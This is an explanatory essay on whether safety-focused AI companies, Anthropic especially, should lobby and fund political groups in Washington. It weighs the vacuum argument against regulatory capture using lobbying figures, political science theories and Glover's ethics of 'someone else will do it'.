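# Should safety-minded AI companies take part in Washington policymaking or stay out of it?

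## Which companies and which parts of Washington does the question concern?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Some of these companies say that their own products could one day do severe harm and that the government should regulate them. They also employ lobbyists in Washington, and one of them, Anthropic, has given millions of dollars to a group that backs candidates for Congress. People in AI governance have long disagreed about whether such companies should take part in making policy. Supporters usually argue that if careful companies stay out, less careful actors will decide the policy (the vacuum argument). Critics reply that a company bends rules toward its own interests even when it means well, and that legislators may scrutinize a company less if it is known for caution.

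Taking part, or engagement, means any deliberate attempt by a company to shape public policy, such as giving evidence, lobbying or funding political groups. Staying out, or abstention, means making no such attempt while still obeying the law and answering official requests.

### What makes a company safety-minded

A safety-minded company is an AI company that says it gives weight to preventing severe harm from AI and that supports some binding rules on itself. Outsiders can check part of a company's claim to this label, such as whether it has endorsed a bill, but it is much harder for them to see what the company does when safety and revenue conflict.

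Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. On its *Policy* web page, the company argues that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone". It says it has supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also wants developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, bring in independent evaluators and disclose safety incidents. But it also calls for strict export controls on advanced chips, protection against rivals who train their models on American ones, and faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. These may all be good policies, but they would also help Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of electricity. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the company supports them out of conviction or self-interest.

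It is also unclear which companies count as safety-minded. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has professed concern about dangerous AI since its founding. Yet Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology firms, counts OpenAI among the companies pushing Congress to wipe out state AI laws wholesale. Whether OpenAI qualifies may depend on whether one goes by its professed concern or its position on state laws. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have also signed safety promises, so if signing were enough, the label would cover nearly the whole industry and there would be little reason to ask about safety-minded companies separately. The question matters most for companies that ask for legal duties they could otherwise avoid.

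### Where Washington makes AI policy

Only Congress can pass a federal statute. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from the technology. Most bills of any kind die in committee, so much lobbying consists of helping to advance or stall a bill and proposing changes to its text.

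Much of the fight in Congress concerns preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Because states have legislated on AI ahead of Congress, a broad preemption law could cancel most of the binding rules that American developers now face. It would replace many state rules with a single federal standard if it came with strong federal duties, but it would mostly remove rules if those duties were weak or absent.

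Federal agencies fill in the details of laws. An agency that wants to issue a rule normally publishes a draft, accepts written comments for a month or two, and must answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final. Anyone may comment, but large companies have legal departments to help them do it, and most individuals don't. Agencies can also act on a single company with little warning. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company's models went offline and it scrambled to negotiate. A company in that position can hardly avoid talking to the government. Whether it is answering an official request or shaping policy depends on what it asks for.

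The White House works through executive orders and through promises that companies offer or that it extracts from them. One order asks developers to submit models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Another targeted state AI laws. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) attributes that order to pressure from the venture capital firm, a major investor in AI start-ups. Johnston writes for a campaigning organisation, so this may overstate the firm's influence.

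The most prominent promise is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check those controls, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. This gives companies a reason to care about the wording of a pledge, because it could later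 become the first draft of a statute.

Some executives also have a standing role in the administration. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) names four members of the White House's AI advisory council: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. Issue One is a political reform group critical of such ties, but the appointments are public.

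Standards bodies attract less notice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical guidance that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models. Anthropic says it submits its models to CAISI before release and has pressed for well-funded teams at NIST. The company also holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where developers work on safety practices. A company's engineers may have more influence in these bodies than its lobbyists have in Congress, because someone has to define what counts as an adequate test and few people outside the companies have tested a frontier model.

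Trade associations lobby on behalf of their members. TechNet and NetChoice represent technology companies, and the US Chamber of Commerce represents business in general. The Chamber has reported about $1.4 billion of federal lobbying since 2007, more than any other organisation in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a compilation of the official filings. A company with no lobbyists of its own still takes part in policymaking if it pays dues to a group that lobbies. A company can also endorse a bill in public while its association works against it.

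American law forbids companies to give money to federal candidates, but companies and their employees can spend on elections in other ways. Employees can pool their own donations in a political action committee, or PAC. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026 to give to candidates of both parties, with each employee's contribution capped at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A company can also give to a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, or to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby and do some campaigning and generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public. Both sides of the AI debate have funded such groups. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic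 Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz put $25 million into the rival Leading the Future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

The question also concerns government contracts. When an agency buys AI, the contract sets what the system may do and what checks it must pass, and a large buyer's terms can spread to the rest of the market. Anthropic says that all three branches of the federal government have access to Claude. Axios reports that the company has also lobbied on Defense Department procurement. In early 2026, it clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A company that stopped lobbying could still shape policy through the conditions on which it agrees to sell.

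### Degrees of taking part

Companies seek more influence in some ways of taking part than in others. They seek the least when they answer questions. If a Senate committee asks how a model performed on a test for biological weapons knowledge, a company that only answers the question is still staying out. A company seeks more influence when it publishes evidence. Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses millions of conversations with Claude to track how AI is changing work, recommends no particular bill, but the company chose what to measure and hopes policymakers will read it.

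Filing a comment on a draft rule means asking for a specific outcome. It happens on the record, where opponents can read the comment and rebut it. Lobbying aims at the same kind of outcome through direct contact with officials and their staff, mostly in private, and it usually continues for as long as the bill or rule is alive. Funding political groups seeks the most, because the company is trying to affect who makes the decisions as well as what they decide. (The order is one of influence sought. A good technical comment may well change more than a badly spent million dollars.)

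A company that abstained fully would do no more than answer official requests. Very few people propose that, and partial abstention is more practical. A company could lobby but keep its money out of elections. It could work with NIST on tests and leave Congress alone. It could also speak up only about the safety rules that would bind it, and keep silent on chips, copyright, energy and procurement. Of the three, this last limit would best answer the suspicion that safety is a cover for commerce, but it would also require the company to give up the most. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, and Anthropic's list included health care and an Energy Department research programme called the Genesis Mission.

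All of these restraints reflect a worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture does not require bribery or even bad faith. A rule that suits a company is not necessarily a sign of capture, because it can also serve the public, which makes capture easy to allege but hard to prove.

### Who is in Washington now

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. These reports are the best public measure of a company's presence in Washington, but they leave out a lot. Testimony to a congressional committee and comments on a draft rule do not count as lobbying contacts under the Act. Money for super PACs appears in separate filings, and the public cannot always trace it.

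By POGO's tally, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta's spending has barely moved, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

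For the second quarter of 2026 a fuller comparison is possible. The figures below are Issue One's, apart from Amazon's.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet, the parent of Google | $5.3 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million |
| Microsoft | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Two discrepancies could mislead readers who check these numbers elsewhere. Axios gives $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter because Alphabet files through more than one subsidiary, as Fortune (2026) explains. The second discrepancy is larger: POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own totals, which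 LegiList notes are already meant to include those fees. If so, $7.5 million is too high, but the 61% growth could still be about right if POGO counted the same way in both years.

Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together reported spending more than nine times as much on lobbying as Anthropic did. That ratio overstates their advantage on AI, because they also lobby on many other issues. In late 2025 Meta's filings covered children's online safety as well as AI regulation and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Nearly all of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI. Still, the older companies have far more lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table other than Amazon, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one of the 324 came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

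Andreessen Horowitz's influence is harder to measure by lobbying spending, because lobbying is probably the smaller part of it. The firm did raise its lobbying budget in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But one founder also sits on the White House council, both founders fund Leading the Future, and Johnston reports that former partners of the firm have taken senior government posts. Smaller companies are starting to lobby too. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026.

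AI is still a small part of federal lobbying. Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Federal lobbying of all kinds totaled $5.33 billion that year.

Among the companies that could plausibly be called safety-minded, Anthropic has grown fastest in Washington. In September 2025 its head of policy, Jack Clark, said in Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* that the company would double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026, having outgrown a shared workspace. The staff were to work on policy, trust and safety, and products. Clark also said that Anthropic wanted Congress to make AI companies publish their safety practices and risk assessments, and that it had backed California's bill because a federal law might come too late. Fortune reports that the company's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter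 of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. It spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than the figure of about $3.1 million that Quartz (2026) gives, apparently for all of 2025.

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond lobbying current officeholders and advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*). According to the job description, this person will work out who is likely to run in each party, offer candidates and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations, and plan for the party conventions and the handover of power. Anthropic says it wants every serious candidate to understand the technology and the case for governing it well.

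Corporate staff often deal with presidential campaigns, but Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company formalise that contact as Anthropic has. He took the purpose to be "shaping or staving off" regulation. Anthropic would hardly deny "shaping", but "staving off" fits badly with its endorsement of several laws that bind it. The same team will also run the company's political funding, which is awkward because a candidate it briefs on AI policy will know that the people giving the briefing have a say in where the money goes. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contact with officials, so briefings for a candidate who holds no federal office need not appear in the quarterly figures.

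Safe Superintelligence is the frontier developer most likely to be staying out. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Komo's *What is Safe Superintelligence?* describes a laboratory of about 50 people that aims only to build a safe superintelligent system and was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 despite having no product or revenue. The company did not sign the September accord, and it is not among the companies whose spending Issue One itemised, but this is weak evidence that it has no lobbyist. Even if it has none, a laboratory with nothing on sale has little for an agency to regulate or buy, so we could infer little from its absence about what Anthropic or OpenAI would lose by staying out.

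Small lobbying totals can also mislead by understating a company's involvement. Musk's social network X reported only $190,000 in lobbying in the second quarter, yet Musk signed the accord at the White House on behalf of xAI. No developer with a leading model on the market has clearly stayed out of Washington, so there is no direct comparison between one that abstained and one that took part.

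## Why might staying out leave policy to less careful actors?

The vacuum argument for taking part rests on five premises:

1. Washington will make AI policy whether or not careful companies take part.
2. Other companies and investors will press for the policy they prefer.
3. Officials respond to the people who press them.
4. The careful company would have pressed for something better.
5. Nobody else would fill its place.

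The conclusion depends on all five premises being at least roughly true. For example, if someone else would make the same case just as well, the company can stay out without making policy worse.

### Who makes the argument

In February 2026, Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by strategists from both parties, and wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others developed AI policy. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to safeguards, while few organised efforts existed on the other side. It also denied any self-interest, arguing that good AI policy means more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers.

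By July, when Anthropic gave another $20 million, it was asking for more. It argued that transparency alone was no longer enough, pointing to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. It wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators and ultimately be able to block a dangerous release. Anthropic described the gift as a way to "raise the salience" of the debate, but Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026) described it as the AI sector's latest attempt to gain influence while the government considers more oversight.

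Anthropic says that Public First Action may not spend either gift on influencing elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, which backs congressional candidates who favour mandatory testing and audits, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), relaying Bloomberg. The restriction on the company's gifts may also limit campaign spending less than it seems to, since a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

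Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to pass a law. He thinks that visible risks and a public backlash have now opened a "window of opportunity" in which policymakers will listen. If he is right, a company that stays out today gives up more than it would have in 2023. Anthropic made a similar claim in the advertisement for its presidential programme, which said that decisions over the next two years "will shape the future enormously". But Katie Harbath, a technology policy adviser, told Forlini to see the programme as the start of a relationship with whoever is in the White House in 2029, which any large company would want.

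Anthropic has also used a version of this argument to answer its critics. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic was committed to "constructive engagement", which meant supporting the policies it agreed with and proposing alternatives to those it didn't.

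### Two theories of how lobbying works

Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This would be a waste if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds or buying votes. The evidence for vote buying is also thin. One study found that farm groups raised their contributions by only about $180 around key votes on the 1985 farm bill, which is too little to be a plausible price for a vote.

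Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain the pattern by treating lobbying as help for legislators. A legislator cares about many issues but lacks the time and staff for most of them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist can give a friendly office policy analysis, amendment text, and information about which colleagues are wavering. One senator told a researcher that lobbyists could teach him in half an hour what would take hours of reading.

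Hall and Deardorff model this with a budget line, along which a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Lobbying doesn't change her preferences but lets her get more done with the same effort. If the lobbyist gives her material for a speech she was going to give anyway, she saves time and may spend most of it on other issues. Usually, though, she has to put in work of her own to use the help. For example, if she likes an idea for an amendment, she might tell an assistant to drop what he is doing and work on it with the lobbyist. The help then works like a matching grant, and her effort shifts toward the lobbyist's issue and often away from others.

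Suppose a senator wants mandatory testing of frontier models but has one assistant for all of technology policy. If no careful company offers to help, she will probably do less to advance testing, even though she still supports it. Meanwhile, legislators allied with opponents of testing will have plenty of help with their own bills. This seems to be the most plausible way that staying out would leave policy to less careful actors, because nobody has to change their mind.

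Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, offer another explanation for why groups lobby legislators who already lean their way, which is that they do it to offset lobbying by opponents. In their theory, legislators are unsure what a policy will do or what their voters think of it, and lobbyists on each side bring the information that suits them. A senator who leans toward a testing rule might switch if she hears only from its opponents, so its supporters go to see her as well. Their visit may look wasted, because she votes as she was already inclined to. If this theory is right, a company that stays out can lose votes it thought were safe.

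Hall and Deardorff doubt that Austen-Smith and Wright's theory fits the evidence. If it were right, they argue, the only allies groups would lobby are the lukewarm ones, and they would lobby undecided legislators even more. Studies find instead that groups concentrate on their allies and seldom approach the undecided. But Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists will try to persuade when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote will decide the matter and the result is in doubt. A floor vote on preemption could easily meet all three conditions. AI is also a new issue, and many members of Congress probably have no settled view on it, so the theory may fit AI better than it fits farm policy.

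The two theories also differ on counter-mobilisation, the extra effort that opponents make in response to a company's own. If lobbying is help for friends, one side's choice of whom to lobby should depend little on what the other side does. But if it is meant to offset an opponent, each visit gives the other side a reason to make one, and both can sincerely call their own spending defensive. Scholars have used this second idea widely. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* traces it through work on why groups lobby their friends and federal agencies, and on why interest groups form, for which it cites a 1951 book by Truman. InternetUA describes the safety donors of 2026 in these terms, as responding to the super PAC Leading the Future.

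### A worked example

A simple contest formula shows how these pieces fit together:

Chance of success = own side's effort / total effort

In a hypothetical example, supporters of a safety rule put in 40 units of effort and opponents put in 125.

| Situation | Supporters' effort | Opponents' effort | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | 40 | 125 | 24% |
| The company adds 40 | 80 | 125 | 39% |
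| Opponents then add 60 | 80 | 185 | 30% |

The company's joining raises the chance by about 15 percentage points, and the opponents' response then lowers it by about 9. Opponents would have to double their effort to 250 to cancel the gain completely, because only the ratio between the two sides' efforts matters. So counter-mobilisation alone makes joining harmful only if opponents increase their effort by a larger proportion than supporters do.

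The company can help the rule more by staying out if other groups would step in. Suppose that these groups would add 20 units and that opponents wouldn't react to them. The rule's chance would then be 60 out of 185, or 32%, compared with 30% when the company takes part and provokes its opponents.

The formula leaves out what the rule contains. A company might make a bill more likely to pass while also weakening it. If having no law is worth nothing, a 39% chance of the weakened bill is better than a 24% chance of the original only if the weakened bill is at least 62% as good. After opponents respond, it has to be at least 80% as good. People can agree about how much a company's lobbying improves a bill's chances and still disagree about whether the company should lobby, because they disagree about how much the lobbying weakens the bill.

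The formula also assumes that a unit of effort is equally useful to both sides, although stopping a bill is probably easier than passing one. It ignores what voters want and what officials already believe, and it may exaggerate the importance of effort. *Informational Lobbying*, a review that attaches rough probabilities to its conclusions, gives an 80% probability that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely to succeed than their poorer opponents, and only a 60% probability that the balance of lobbying influences outcomes.

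### How well the premises hold

Congress, the agencies and the states will keep making decisions about AI with or without Anthropic. But in its February statement Anthropic complained that there was "no federal framework on the horizon", so its immediate fear was that Congress would do nothing. The argument that staying out leaves policy to less careful actors still holds in a modified form, because inaction suits companies that would rather not have rules. However, persuading Congress to start a bill is different from improving one that is already moving. A company that sets out to draw more attention to AI shares some responsibility for what Congress then passes, which could be a weak federal law that preempts stronger state ones.

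The best-supported premise is that others will press their case. The older technology companies spend far more on lobbying than Anthropic does, and Leading the Future is well funded. It is less clear how much worse their preferred policies are. According to InternetUA, OpenAI and its supporters are lobbying for lighter federal rules that focus on transparency, and Anthropic was asking for a federal transparency standard in 2025. Amodei also writes that his peers have come around to positions Anthropic has held for years. If Anthropic's rivals are only a year or so behind it, staying out would leave the country with the safety policies Anthropic favored about a year earlier. Amodei would regard that as a serious loss, because he thinks government action is already at least a year behind the technology. People who expect slower progress have less reason to worry about the delay.

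Both theories give reasons to think that officials respond to lobbying, though Hall and Deardorff would expect it to affect how legislators spend their time more than how they vote. Officials can also respond by turning against the lobbyist. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which the company warns investors that political engagement could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". President Trump has called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Under an administration this hostile, the company's endorsement might even hurt a bill. The contest formula rules out that possibility because it counts all effort as help.

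It is harder to show that the company that stayed out would have pushed for better policy. Much of what Anthropic asks for would bind Anthropic itself, and in the same filing it told investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so this is only modest evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice. Lansing is suspicious, noting that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. He also cites a Politico report that by October 2026 Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. He concludes that Anthropic does not want regulation "taken out of its own hands". Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early could have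 imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers.

Both accounts are consistent with the public record. But the argument that staying out leaves policy to less careful actors doesn't fully fit SB 1047, because some of the people who would have shaped that bill without Anthropic wanted stricter rules than the company did. On a bill like that, a careful company's absence could leave policy to more careful actors. The argument is easier to defend when the alternative is a bill written by companies that want few rules, because Anthropic's proposal then only has to be better than theirs.

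The claim that nobody else would fill the company's place looks the weakest. In a February statement, Anthropic cited polling in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so legislators have reasons to act that don't depend on one company. In 2025 Anthropic joined many other AI companies in opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Nextgov, and the proposal failed. Because so many others also opposed it, Anthropic's contribution was probably replaceable.

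Hall and Deardorff also expect legislators to welcome help from public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer, because those groups can supply research and labour. Such groups are often more credible, and the press tends to treat their reports more favourably than a company's. But Hall and Deardorff doubt that this offsets the advantage of groups that can pay for more analysis and more lobbyists.

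Some groups that could replace a safety-minded company in Washington may also depend on money from the company or its allies. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported for the conservative Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about the harms of AI. Those allies might well keep giving if Anthropic left Washington, but Anthropic itself has promised $40 million to Public First Action. If the company stopped both lobbying and funding politics, the groups that could have replaced it might shrink at the same time. It is also unclear whether other groups could supply the technical knowledge of a frontier developer.

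### "If I don't, someone worse will"

People use a moral form of the vacuum argument well outside AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* gives the example of Tony Blair, who in 2002 defended British arms exports by saying that if Britain stopped, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which *Etyka* published in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*.

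One of Glover's main cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover observes that a contract killer could say the same. But Glover thinks the excuse is hard to dismiss for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences, so he looks for consequences the scientist has overlooked.

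Glover finds several effects that favor refusing the job. The scientist is free to do more useful work, and he can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also slightly lower the standing of that research among his colleagues. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly to hold the research back, he will have to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine that habit to one part of life. Still, Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

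A company that stayed out of Washington could put the money it saved into safety research, and it could criticise its rivals' lobbying with more authority. People might also take its warnings about AI more seriously if they did not suspect it of wanting something from Congress. Sacks would have found it harder to accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering for commercial gain if the company had asked for no laws.

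Glover describes what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something leads others to join them. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Lobbying can spiral in the same way if each side's spending prompts the other to spend more. The company's decision to join would then cost more than its own budget shows.

Glover also rejects the idea that harms too small to notice count for nothing. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so none of them noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers lose their entire lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if a dozen other companies are winning small loopholes in a law, a company can't excuse its own by saying that the law as a whole remains sound.

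Some people would refuse the chemical weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks it gives too much weight to avoiding personal wrongdoing when other people may suffer as a result. The principle also has less force against lobbying than against making chemical weapons. The scientist needs an excuse because the work itself is bad, but there is nothing obviously wrong with openly asking Congress for a safety law.

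The company's position also differs from the scientist's because he defends his choice by saying that it makes no difference, while the vacuum argument only works if the company's choice does. A company with enough influence to improve a law also has enough to skew it in its own favour, so it can't answer worries about its power by saying that it has little influence. The argument is also easy to abuse, because nearly every company can find a competitor that it considers less responsible. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, mentions a similar danger, that people who accepted this reasoning would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour.

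Anthropic uses the same reasoning to justify building frontier AI. Lansing quotes the company's constitution for Claude, which calls the decision a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument is weaker for building AI than for lobbying. Congress would face the question of how to regulate AI even if Anthropic closed its Washington office, but a company that builds frontier models helps bring about the powerful AI it says is coming regardless, and each strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

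One can therefore consistently think that Anthropic should not have built Claude and that, now that it has, it should lobby for strict rules. But the two decisions are connected, because a developer needs enormous revenue and computing power to stay at the frontier, which gives it a commercial stake in the rules it asks Congress to write.

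## How can taking part turn into regulatory capture?

A company with money at stake in a law can still ask for a good law, so suspicion about its motives does little to establish regulatory capture. Scholars of regulation have tried to say what else an accuser would need to show.

### The standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book of essays they edited in 2013. An accuser should first say what policy would serve the public, clearly enough that others can dispute it. The accuser then has to show that the actual policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted, that the industry intended the move, and that its efforts plausibly caused much of it. By this standard, the fact that a rule suits a company is not by itself evidence of capture.

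*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler definition of capture for AI policy, adapted partly from Carpenter. Capture occurs when industry influence produces an outcome that goes against the public interest. A bad law that companies didn't influence isn't capture, and neither is heavy lobbying that ends in a good law. This definition may fit safety-minded companies better because it doesn't mention intent. A company can sincerely believe that a rule is good for everyone partly because it benefits the company.

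Both versions need some agreement about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Officials can also keep adopting what companies propose without having been captured. AI companies often know the most about how to test a model, so even an official with no bias toward them would adopt many of their proposals.

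### Why a company might want to be regulated

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it more than anyone else does. The state can compel people to do things, which even the largest company can't. Stigler thought industries would try to use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, help or hurt related products, and hold up prices.

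Stigler noticed that influential industries seldom ask the government for cash, because subsidies attract new competitors who take a share. Oil refiners, for example, got limits on oil imports instead. These limits cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if it could have kept new refiners from sharing it.

Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler found that the limits depended on the quality of the roads, as they would if legislators cared only about protecting them. But the limits were also looser where many farmers owned trucks, and stricter where railways made mostly short hauls and so had the most to lose. These three factors explained about half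 of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The favoritism toward railways was most obvious in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

A weight limit on trucks could protect roads from damage and railways from competition. An AI safety law could likewise reduce risk and shield established AI companies from competitors, so asking whether its stated purpose is real doesn't help much in identifying capture.

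Many scholars think Stigler went too far. An essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though people now associate the term with him.) The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that do good overall can still weigh more heavily on small firms. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe far more easily than small ones can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

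### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains why an industry would want a rule, but legislators need a reason they can give to voters. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes where that reason often comes from. In 1976, Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal office that reviewed proposed rules. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

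Yandle uses the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because they close their legal competitors for a day. Legislators can please both groups while talking only about morals. Yandle thought such alliances do best when the public is already worried about the problem.

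The public is worried about AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the technology's risks to society as high and only 25% said the same of its benefits. Anthropic is an odd case because it would be both Baptist and bootlegger, since it warns about the danger of AI and also sells it.

The Baptists in Yandle's theory can still be right, since closing the bars may well reduce drinking. But bootleggers will oppose some of what the Baptists want, such as arresting illegal sellers. So a company's position is most informative on the parts of a bill where its interests conflict with the case for safety. A company that wants everyone to run tests but opposes penalties for itself looks more like a bootlegger than one that accepts both. Anthropic's record is mixed. In July 2024 it offered to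 support SB 1047 if California amended it. One amendment it requested would have prevented the state from enforcing the law before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. By July 2026 the company was asking for fines and for a power to block dangerous releases.

### When the same duty costs a rival more

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They pointed out that a company is better off competing against high-cost firms than low-cost ones, so the strategy can be profitable even if no rival goes out of business.

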